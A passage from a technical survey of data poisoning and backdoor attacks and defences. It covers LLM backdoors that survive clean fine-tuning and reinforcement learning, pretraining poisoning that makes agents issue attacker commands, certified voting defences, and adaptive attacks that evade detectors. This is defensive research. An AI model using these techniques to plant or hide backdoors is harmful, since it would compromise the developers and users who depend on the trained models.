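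Trusted data may help when it comes before the poison as well as after it, which complicates the case for putting it last. With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier clean examples made the backdoor harder to learn. Consistent with this, an attacker who put the poisoned examples last needed fewer of them when the dataset was smaller.

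The attack failed when the poisoned examples came at the end of training, because the learning rate had fallen by then and they barely changed the weights. For the same reason, trusted data placed at the end would presumably be less effective at removing a backdoor, so a trainer who wants to finish on clean data may need to keep the rate higher for that stage.

Clean training weakened a backdoor more slowly in a pretraining test. Souly and colleagues inserted five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia-6.9B's training, which taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success fell roughly logarithmically over about 1,000 subsequent clean steps, so each further reduction took many more steps than the last.

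Examples that directly contradict the backdoor can work faster. Training a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of a similar language-switching backdoor to below 30%. But choosing such examples requires knowing what the backdoor does.

### Backdoors that survive clean training

As in triggerless poisoning, the effect of a training step depends on the directions of the gradients. Training on clean data weakens a backdoor if the clean gradients oppose the backdoor's gradients, and strengthens it if they point in roughly the same direction.

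In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) exploited this by choosing trigger words whose gradient aligns with that of the clean task. They planted the backdoor using SST-2, a film-review dataset, and then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data. The models' task was to judge sentiment, and the attack aimed to make them refuse to answer rather than give the wrong sentiment. The table shows attack success before and after the clean fine-tuning.

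| Model | Ordinary trigger | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 100% → 100% |

After further training on programming and mathematics, the optimised triggers still worked at least 99% of the time. That training included some clean SST-2 examples to preserve the models' ability to judge sentiment. Without them, attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, but sentiment accuracy also dropped to 81%, so the clean examples had helped to preserve both the backdoor and the skill. Reversing the order of the two clean stages made little difference, and attack success was still 98% at the end.

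Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that write and execute code. The attacker supplies a backdoored model, and the developer trains it on clean examples of completed tasks. This clean training cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20% across three model sizes. Later reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving programming problems, left most of the remaining backdoor in place. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to survive clean training, the attack on the seven-billion-parameter model still succeeded 74% of the time after clean training and 76% after reinforcement learning.

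Those attackers controlled the model before the developer received it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could only add text to the pretraining data, and everything after pretraining was clean. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a model with four billion weights produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered prompts. The figure was 13.1% for the smallest model, and 10.5% for the largest one when the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of an ordinary-looking file path. Attack success was low before the clean fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format of its instructions, so a test at that point could have missed the backdoor.

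All of these models generate text, but a similar problem affects image classifiers. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns partly by imitating the outputs of a "teacher". In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained students on clean ImageNet images using backdoored teachers. Four ordinary attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, succeeded at least 96% of the time against the teachers but less than 1% of the time against the students, because the students never saw a trigger during training and couldn't learn its effect.

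The attack succeeded 95% to 99% of the time when the attacker instead chose a pattern that already occurs in many natural images and relabelled the training images that contained it. The students then saw the pattern in their clean data, along with the teacher's wrong answers. The success rate was 0% with a smaller set of clean images that left out the target class, but that is little help if the student needs to recognise that class. A student trained only on correct labels, without a teacher, would not learn the false rule this way.

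### When more clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can also help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small MNIST classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. The rate rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set.

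In the original training set, every digit from 0 to 4 had the patch. The network could fit the labels by learning to label either patched images or all digits from 0 to 4 as 7. The clean images ruled out the second option. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so extra training data alone doesn't explain the increase.

Patched test images of the digits 0 to 4 were almost always classified as 7, both before and after the clean images arrived. Afterwards, the backdoor also worked on digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

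Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor in a language model appeared only after they added clean data. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B always to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name "Michael". These poisoned lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for prompts with no name, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

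They explain this with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and the strength stays at 0.03. The formula doesn't explain every result. For instance, another model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data at all.

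Dilution is therefore an unreliable defence. It had almost no effect in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, and it can make the attack stronger when the clean data is closely matched. A trainer also cannot clear a batch of purchased data by training on it alone and finding no backdoor. The test has to include the rest of the dataset, because a backdoor may appear only when the two are combined.

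The effect is probably smaller in the usual classifier experiments, because their training sets already contain clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones. A poisoned CIFAR-10 contains thousands of ordinary frog images alongside those with a trigger. Souly and colleagues also paired each poisoned fine-tuning example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger, which may partly explain why further clean data made so little difference. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data, so it is unclear whether contrasting examples would have the same effect if they came last.

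### Little evidence for classifiers

Very little research tests a deliberate ordering as a defence for classifiers. The closest experiments fine-tune a poisoned network on cleaner data, which amounts to putting that data last, and their results vary widely. In the NT-ML tests, fine-tuning on a small trusted set weakened most attacks but left the label-consistent attack working about half the time. In the ABL tests, fine-tuning after deleting the suspect images barely affected BadNets, though the remaining data may still have contained some poison.

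Other defences use order or timing without testing the effect of presentation order. ABL's isolation step uses the order in which the network learns examples, and some certified defences use each example's arrival date. ASD starts with trusted images and admits others gradually, but it also withholds the labels of suspect images, so its results can't show how much the order contributes.

A direct test of ordering would train the same classifier on the same examples and labels, changing only whether the trusted data comes first, comes last or is mixed in. The learning rate would need to stay constant, since Souly and colleagues found that a falling rate can reverse the effect of placing poison last. The test should also include a trigger designed to survive clean training, because ordinary triggers would make the ordering policy look safer than it is.

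## Guarantees from voting models and bounded training

An experiment can only show that a defence stops the attacks someone tried. A certificate against poisoning guarantees that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. The earlier certificates did the same for altered test inputs, but here the size is the number of training examples the attacker changes. One way to get this guarantee is to train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so that each poisoned example affects only a few votes. The other is to train one model and calculate how far poisoned examples could have moved its weights.

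### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the basic voting method, DPA:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$.
2. The program trains a separate model on each group.
3. At test time, each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

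Suppose the attacker adds one example. The rule depends only on that example, so it joins one group and leaves the others exactly as they were. The program sorts the examples in each group and fixes the random seed, so the other $k-1$ models come out identical and vote as before. The proof assumes the worst about the remaining model, namely that the attacker can choose its vote. Moving one vote from the leading class to a rival narrows the gap between them by two. Deleting an example also affects only one group, so $r$ insertions or deletions narrow the gap by at most $2r$. If the leading class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction therefore can't change as long as

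$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The indicator adds one vote for any rival that would win a tie. Editing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the edited version may fall into a different group. In a graph, where examples are linked, one change can affect several groups. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) handles this case by dividing the bound by the number of groups one change can affect.

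The table shows how the result changes when 50 models vote on a single image and the attacker takes votes from the true class.

| Changed votes | True class | Runner-up | Fourth class | Attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 to the runner-up | 21 | 21 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 to the runner-up | 20 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| 13 to the target | 17 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| 14 to the target | 16 | 12 | 5 | 17 |

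Nine changed votes produce a tie with the runner-up, so DPA guarantees the prediction against nine changes if the true class wins ties and against eight if the runner-up does. Making the target class win takes 14 changed votes under either tie rule. The target starts 27 votes behind, and each vote moved to it from the true class closes the gap by two, which leaves it one vote behind after 13 changes and one ahead after 14.

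Sometimes the attacker must also take votes from the runner-up. For example, the true class might have 24 votes, the runner-up 18, another class 5 and the target 3. Moving 11 votes from the true class to the target would put the target ahead of the true class by 14 to 13, but the runner-up would win with 18. The attacker would need to move 13 votes in total from the true class and the runner-up to the target, or 12 if the target wins ties.

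*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) turned this count into a general algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation. The printed formula seems to return the target's final number of votes, 17 in the first example, instead of the 14 that change. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the reported guarantees are slightly too high wherever the target already had some votes.

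### What small groups cost

A certificate from $k$ groups can cover at most about $k/2$ changes, so using more groups raises this limit. But each model then has less training data and makes more mistakes. The last column of Levine and Feizi's results gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
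|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into 50 groups leaves each model with about 1,000 images. The vote is 70% accurate, compared with about 94% for the undefended networks in most of the tests above, though those networks used a larger architecture. In return, half of the test images are safe from up to nine changes to the training set, or 0.018% of its size. The gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes.

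The guarantee is much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of images without using the labels, and only the labels need to be split into groups. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, this version had 89.02% accuracy and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

Using models that learn from fewer examples may be the main way left to improve these guarantees, because it allows more groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires at least $n$ examples, a training set of $N$ can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn as efficiently as possible.

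### Overlapping groups and run-off votes

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the leading class. Some will fall into groups whose models already vote for another class, where they do less damage. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this fact to tighten the bound with a method called Finite Aggregation. With 50 groups and a spreading degree of 16, the method splits the data into 800 parts and trains 800 models, each on 16 parts. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data on average, but each example is now used to train 16 models.

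Suppose that, of the 16 models trained on one part, ten vote for the true class, four for the runner-up and two for other classes. Poisoning that part can narrow the gap between the true class and the runner-up by two votes for each of the ten models, none for the four and one for each of the two. The total is 22 votes out of 800, whereas the equivalent figure under DPA would be 32. The certificate adds up these reductions for the most damaging parts, given the stated number of changes.

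*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the same models but changes how their votes are counted. The two classes with the most votes go into a second round, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the 50-model example, eight models voted for neither finalist. If seven of them score the true class higher, it wins the run-off by 37 to 13, and the runner-up needs 12 changed votes to tie instead of nine.

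The attacker has other options, and the certificate has to cover the one that needs the fewest changes. The attacker could lift two rivals above the true class in the first round, which takes at least 15 changes in this example, or replace the runner-up with a class that does better head to head against the true class.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method, using 50 groups, classified correctly and certified. The boosted version of DPA trains 16 models per group with different random seeds and averages their scores.

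| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

Finite Aggregation doesn't reduce clean accuracy, which was 70.57% compared with 70.15% for DPA, but *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) fairly calls its improvements modest. It also takes much longer to train. With 250 groups, training took 47.3 hours, compared with about three hours for plain DPA with a run-off, though the run-off lowers clean accuracy slightly.

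Rezaei and colleagues report a much higher figure, 47.61% at 20 changes, for boosted DPA with 32 models per group. On GTSRB, going from 16 to 32 models raised the corresponding figure only from 57.97% to 58.38%, so something besides the number of models may have differed in the CIFAR-10 test.

A run-off doesn't always make a particular target harder to elect. Suppose that all 20 models that didn't vote for the true class rank the attacker's target above it. The attacker moves two votes from the runner-up to the target and six from the true class to the target. The target then reaches the run-off by 11 votes to 10 and wins it by 26 to 24. The attacker has to change only eight votes, compared with 14 under the ordinary count.

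### Voting with language models

Pretrained language models suit this approach because they can learn a task from a few examples. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion weights, to choose the right software tool for a request, training each copy on 100 of 50,000 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the tool the vote selects. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy.

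The largest model they tested was Qwen1.5-4B, which has four billion weights. They trained it and two smaller models on people's preferences between pairs of replies. Because they used 20 groups, no certificate could exceed about ten changes, however large the dataset was. At five changes, they certified that an attacker couldn't force a particular harmful first word (strictly, a token) for at least 95.59% of test prompts. At nine changes, the three models' figures were between 26% and 55%.

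The guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model contains a backdoor, every voter starts with it.

Voting also helped when 10% of the preference data was poisoned, a level at which every group can contain poison and no certificate applies. In the setting where a single model did worst, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and 5.73% of the time against the vote.

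Another way to strengthen these guarantees is to drop the assumption that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses details of the individual models to calculate how many changed labels each model's vote can withstand. With this method, 10 groups sometimes give a stronger guarantee than 1,000.

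### Using the date of each example

Someone who can post one poisoned page can often post thousands, so any assumed limit on the number of poisoned pages is doubtful. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attacker's time instead. It assumes that attackers can choose when to submit data but can't set its date, so no poisoned data can be dated before the attack began.

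In temporal aggregation, the trainer adds one model per period, trained on the latest data, and the most recent models vote on each prediction. Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on one month of data, and an attack began at most eight months ago. The attacker can control only the newest eight models. If the older 16 vote 14 to 2 for "politics" over "travel", "travel" can reach ten votes at most, so the prediction stays "politics" however many examples the attacker submitted.

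A second certificate covers attacks that have already ended. If each model trains on $n$ months of data, an attack that lasted $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ models, so shorter training windows give stronger protection.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 dated news headlines in 41 categories. With 24 one-month models, they could certify a sizeable share of test headlines against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The models used features from a frozen pretrained network, and a single model trained on one month of data was 54.09% accurate without voting. Using such short windows did not reduce accuracy here, because the news changes so quickly that training on a year of data gave slightly worse results. Old models can stay in the vote, so a developer who already retrains every month has almost no extra training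 to do.

An attacker who began more than 12 months ago could still control a majority of 24 monthly models, so even a unanimous vote would not rule out that the attacker had chosen the result.

### Bounding the weights

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model trained in the usual way. Their program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every training step, it calculates the smallest and largest gradients that any allowed poisoning could produce, given the current limits, and updates the limits accordingly. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the trainer has to clip each example's gradient, as in DP-SGD, because a single example's gradient could otherwise be arbitrarily large.

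Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 0, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of ten examples. Each clean example has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, so its gradient is $\theta - 1$. The attacker can replace one example per batch, and clipping keeps the replacement's gradient between −1 and 1. In the first step, the average gradient is between −1 and −0.8, so the weight ends up between 0.08 and 0.1. In the second step, the clean gradients are between −0.92 and −0.9, so the average is between −0.928 and −0.71 and the weight ends up between 0.151 and 0.193.

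An attacker could only reach weights from 0.153 to 0.191. The calculated range is wider because it combines the lowest weight with a gradient that occurs only at the highest. This gap grows with every step. In a network with many weights, the calculation also lets the attacker poison a different set of examples for each weight, which no real attack could do.

To certify a prediction, the program calculates the range of each class's score over all the weights within the limits. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class, no allowed poisoning can change the prediction. Ruling out one target class is easier, because only one other class has to always score higher than the target.

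Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a small network that sorted retinal scans into normal and abnormal. The new data, images of one rare disease, made up half of each batch of 6,000 images. They could guarantee that the network would be at least as accurate as before fine-tuning, even with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch. The limit applies to each batch, so an attacker could stay within it and poison many more examples over a whole training run.

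With the calculation, training usually takes less than twice as long, but the limits soon become too wide to be useful in deep networks, long training runs and tasks with many classes. Against changed labels on MNIST, the method never did better than DPA, although DPA needed 3,000 models.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with tighter ways to calculate the limits and suggests combining them with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) replaces these limits with an exact guarantee by describing the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. So far this method works only for small linear models, and each result holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

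### When the input carries a trigger

Each of these certificates applies to one prediction on one exact input. A certificate for a photograph of a frog doesn't cover the same photograph with a trigger added, because the models may vote differently on it.

With a voting defence, the defender can calculate a new certificate for each incoming image, including any trigger it contains. Wang and Feizi point out that their theorems work in both directions, so they apply even if the training data is already poisoned, and the same is true of DPA. Suppose 45 of 50 possibly poisoned models classify an image as a frog and five as an airplane. Models trained on the clean data would also have chosen "frog", unless the attacker changed at least 20 examples. Protection against backdoors therefore depends on how clean models respond to the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data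 Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting defences assume the trigger would fail without poisoned data.

To guarantee in advance that no trigger will work, the defender also needs certificates against altered test inputs. In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 models vote for the true class. Suppose the defender can prove that no trigger within a given perturbation budget changes the votes of 26 of those 30. The other 24 of the 50 models might all vote for the target class when the trigger is present. A single poisoned example could then change one more vote and produce a tie at 25 votes each, so the guarantee covers one poisoned example if the true class wins ties and none if the target class does.

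Bounds on weights can also cover triggers, by letting the test image vary along with the weights. On the retinal scans, a trigger that could change each pixel value by 0.009 lowered the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%, even with no poisoned data. An earlier certified defence cited in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* covered only 36% of MNIST against an attacker who changes up to two pixels per image.

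Such budgets also exclude many practical triggers. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certificates for small input changes don't cover physical objects or ordinary features of a scene. A Post-it note on a stop sign, for example, changes far more than two pixels.

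## How the defences are tested and where they fail

Because certificates cover only small attacks, most of the evidence for training-time defences comes from experiments, which tend to follow the same design. In a typical experiment, a researcher poisons about 10% of CIFAR-10 with one attack and one target class, trains an 18-layer network with the defence, and measures clean accuracy and attack success. The researcher then repeats this for a fixed list of attacks, usually including BadNets and Blend, both from 2017.

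*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including methods that repair models after training. Of the defences, 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and about 20% on ImageNet. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does when there is no backdoor.

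### Other networks, datasets and training settings

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Results for the same defence varied widely between networks. With Trap and Replace on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was about 7% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% for a vision transformer.

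Changing the dataset could reverse a ranking of defences. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the data before training, was the only method that worked on ImageNet. It kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%, while the other defences let attacks through, ruined clean accuracy or failed to finish. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift's clean accuracy was only about 12%. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are.

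In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared 16 defences against 12 attacks and found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on three smaller datasets. WaNet and two other attacks with varying triggers generally worked less well on VGG19, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet. A low attack success rate on such a network may therefore have little to do with the defence.

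Triggerless poisoning is just as sensitive to the experimental set-up. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced published attacks and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Feature collision initially succeeded in 92% of trials and Convex Polytope in 88%. With stochastic gradient descent and ordinary random crops and flips, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Flipping the chosen test image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

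Six attacks were tested under the same rules, with a perturbation budget of 8. The table shows how often each succeeded. In the last-layer tests, the attacker knew the network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, last layer only | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 1.33% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0% | 0.67% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
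| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 2.33% | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Gradient matching | – | 26.0% | – | 32.0% |
| Label-consistent | 5.0% | 1.00% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10.0% | 2.67% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

When models were trained from scratch, gradient matching was by far the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, but Bullseye Polytope beat it on Tiny ImageNet. Four of the six attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in both tests, so a defence with no effect would still appear to work against them.

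A routine training setting can also suppress a backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained simple two-class models by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \beta \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Here $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the poisoned examples count, while $\lambda$ sets the penalty $\Omega(w)$ on large weights $w$. Models with a larger penalty learned the backdoor more slowly. Some settings gave high clean accuracy and almost no backdoor. Deep networks may behave differently, but any defence that changes such settings needs to be compared to an undefended network with the same settings.

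### Poisoning rates from zero to 20%

Wu and colleagues found that D-ST and DBD did worse as the amount of poison increased, probably because their filters miss more poisoned images when there are more of them. With fine-tuning on clean data, attack success rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply.

Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor at a low poisoning rate even when it weakens one at a higher rate. In tests with the label-consistent attack at 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network enough to weaken the backdoor. A test at 10% alone would therefore have made fine-tuning look reliable. Methods that identify poisoned examples by how quickly the network learns them can also fail at low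 rates. At 0.3% poisoning, ABL and PIPD found almost none of the poisoned examples.

Abad and colleagues varied the rate from zero to 20%. These are averages for CIFAR-100 over the networks and attacks they tested:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive trigger with reversible labels | 71.6% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
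| CBD | 44.1% | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |

Part of the drop between 1% and 5% may come from averaging over different sets of attacks. The averages at 5% and 20% leave out Narcissus, a clean-label attack that several defences struggled to stop, because it can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100. Each class contains only 1% of the images.

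The "no poison" column shows how each defence affects accuracy when the training data is clean. The least disruptive method tested kept 82.4% accuracy, almost twice that of CBD. CBD's developers had reported almost no loss of accuracy in their own tests on poisoned data.

### Several attacks at once

Anyone can add data to the web, so one dataset may contain poison from several people. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applied seven attacks to CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of the data in total. The network learned all seven backdoors, and its accuracy on clean data fell by less than one percentage point. Combining attacks could also make one of them more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone and more than 90% of the time alongside other attacks.

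Methods that rely on all poisoned images behaving alike have trouble with a mixture of attacks. The network learned some of the attacks faster than clean images and others more slowly. Images poisoned by Narcissus had a higher loss than clean images until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A trainer who isolates the images with the lowest loss may find only the attack that the network learns fastest.

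Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss, which compares each image's loss over many epochs with the losses of 250 trusted images. It scores each image by the distance between its loss curve and the 50 most similar trusted curves. The trainer removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

The next table compares BaDLoss with eight existing defences. The figures are average attack success rates. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

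| Dataset | Eight defences, one attack at a time | Eight defences, all attacks together | BaDLoss, one attack at a time | BaDLoss, all attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 63.4% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| GTSRB | 48.0% | 74.8% | 32.7% | 10.3% |
| Imagenette | 56.0% | 41.7% | 13.1% | 19.2% |

The existing defences did worse against combined attacks than against single attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but not on Imagenette. Combining attacks explains only part of the failure, because many of these defences were already failing against single attacks. In the single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 81.3% with ABL and 79.2% with no defence.

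BaDLoss lowers clean accuracy when there is less poison to remove. Against single attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 85.1% with BaDLoss and 91.9% without a defence. Alex and colleagues warn that the method may also discard too many examples from small classes, whose loss curves are less stable.

Some defences can fail when an attack has more than one target class. Neural Cleanse, a method for finding triggers in trained models, looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach. If the attackers target enough classes, none of them stands out. Jiang and colleagues' version of ABL could have a similar problem, because it infers a single target class from the most suspicious images. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger causes images from each class to be classified as the next class, so there is no single target.

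### Forecasts instead of classes

Jiang and colleagues found that early learning could reveal poisoned data in time-series classification. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences to forecasting, where a model predicts future values instead of a class. The attacker wants the forecast to follow a chosen pattern whenever a trigger appears in the recent data.

The main attack, BackTime, altered some of the channels, the separate series that the model forecasts together. These results are for a traffic dataset. The last column is the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern when the trigger is present, so higher is better for the defender.

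| Defence | Error on clean data | Distance from the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.61 | 14.20 |
| ABL | 18.76 | 14.48 |
| Defensive trigger with reversible labels | 18.97 | 22.40 |
| TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 |

ABL had almost no effect because the loss on poisoned data soon matched the loss on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training windows overlap. Each window contained 12 past and 12 future time steps, so a single altered step could appear in 24 windows. Many supposedly clean windows therefore contained some poison. Filters that score whole windows also did badly, because the attacker had left about 70% of the channels unchanged and those channels dominated the score.

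TimeGuard, the paper's own method, judges each channel separately. It starts with the data that looks most reliable and gradually adds more. The large distance in the table shows that the attacker failed to control the forecast, although the forecast could still be wrong.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that looks for poison relies on some difference between poisoned and clean examples. An adaptive attacker tries to make poison without that difference:

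| What the defence assumes | Examples | Poison that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns poison unusually fast | ABL, PIPD, HARVEY | Poison that it learns at a normal pace |
| Poison forms a separate group in feature space | Spectral signatures | Poison with features like those of clean images |
| Changing an image disturbs the trigger | D-ST | A trigger that survives the change |
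| The label contradicts the image | DBD | Clean-label poison |

The best-known example is Adap-Blend, an adaptive version of the Blend attack by Qi and colleagues (2023). It uses cover samples to make poisoned and clean images harder to separate in feature space. These samples also slow the learning of the backdoor, which breaks the assumption that models learn backdoors quickly.

An attack that evades one check can be easier for another to catch. The network learns the Adap-Blend attack slowly, so it learns to recognise ordinary objects first and can then detect that a poisoned image has the wrong label. This is why the label check of Guo and colleagues works against Adap-Blend but fails against simpler attacks, which the network learns before it can recognise the objects. Adap-Blend's poisoned images also become easier to separate from clean ones in feature space as the poisoning rate rises.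 An attacker who faces both the label check and a feature-space check therefore has less room to adapt.

The strength of the evidence varies among the 58% of papers that consider adaptive attackers. An adaptive test shows little if the attack barely works on an undefended network, as in the gradient-matching test of adversarial training. It also shows little if the poison loses its evasive property when the defender trains a new network, as happened with Trapping and Removing. Outside researchers may try harder to break a defence than its developers do, and an outsider was the first to break the basic trapdoor detector.

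To evade BaDLoss, an adaptive attacker would need poisoned images whose loss changes during training in the same way as the loss of clean images. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think preparing such images may take too many rounds of training to be practical.

### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

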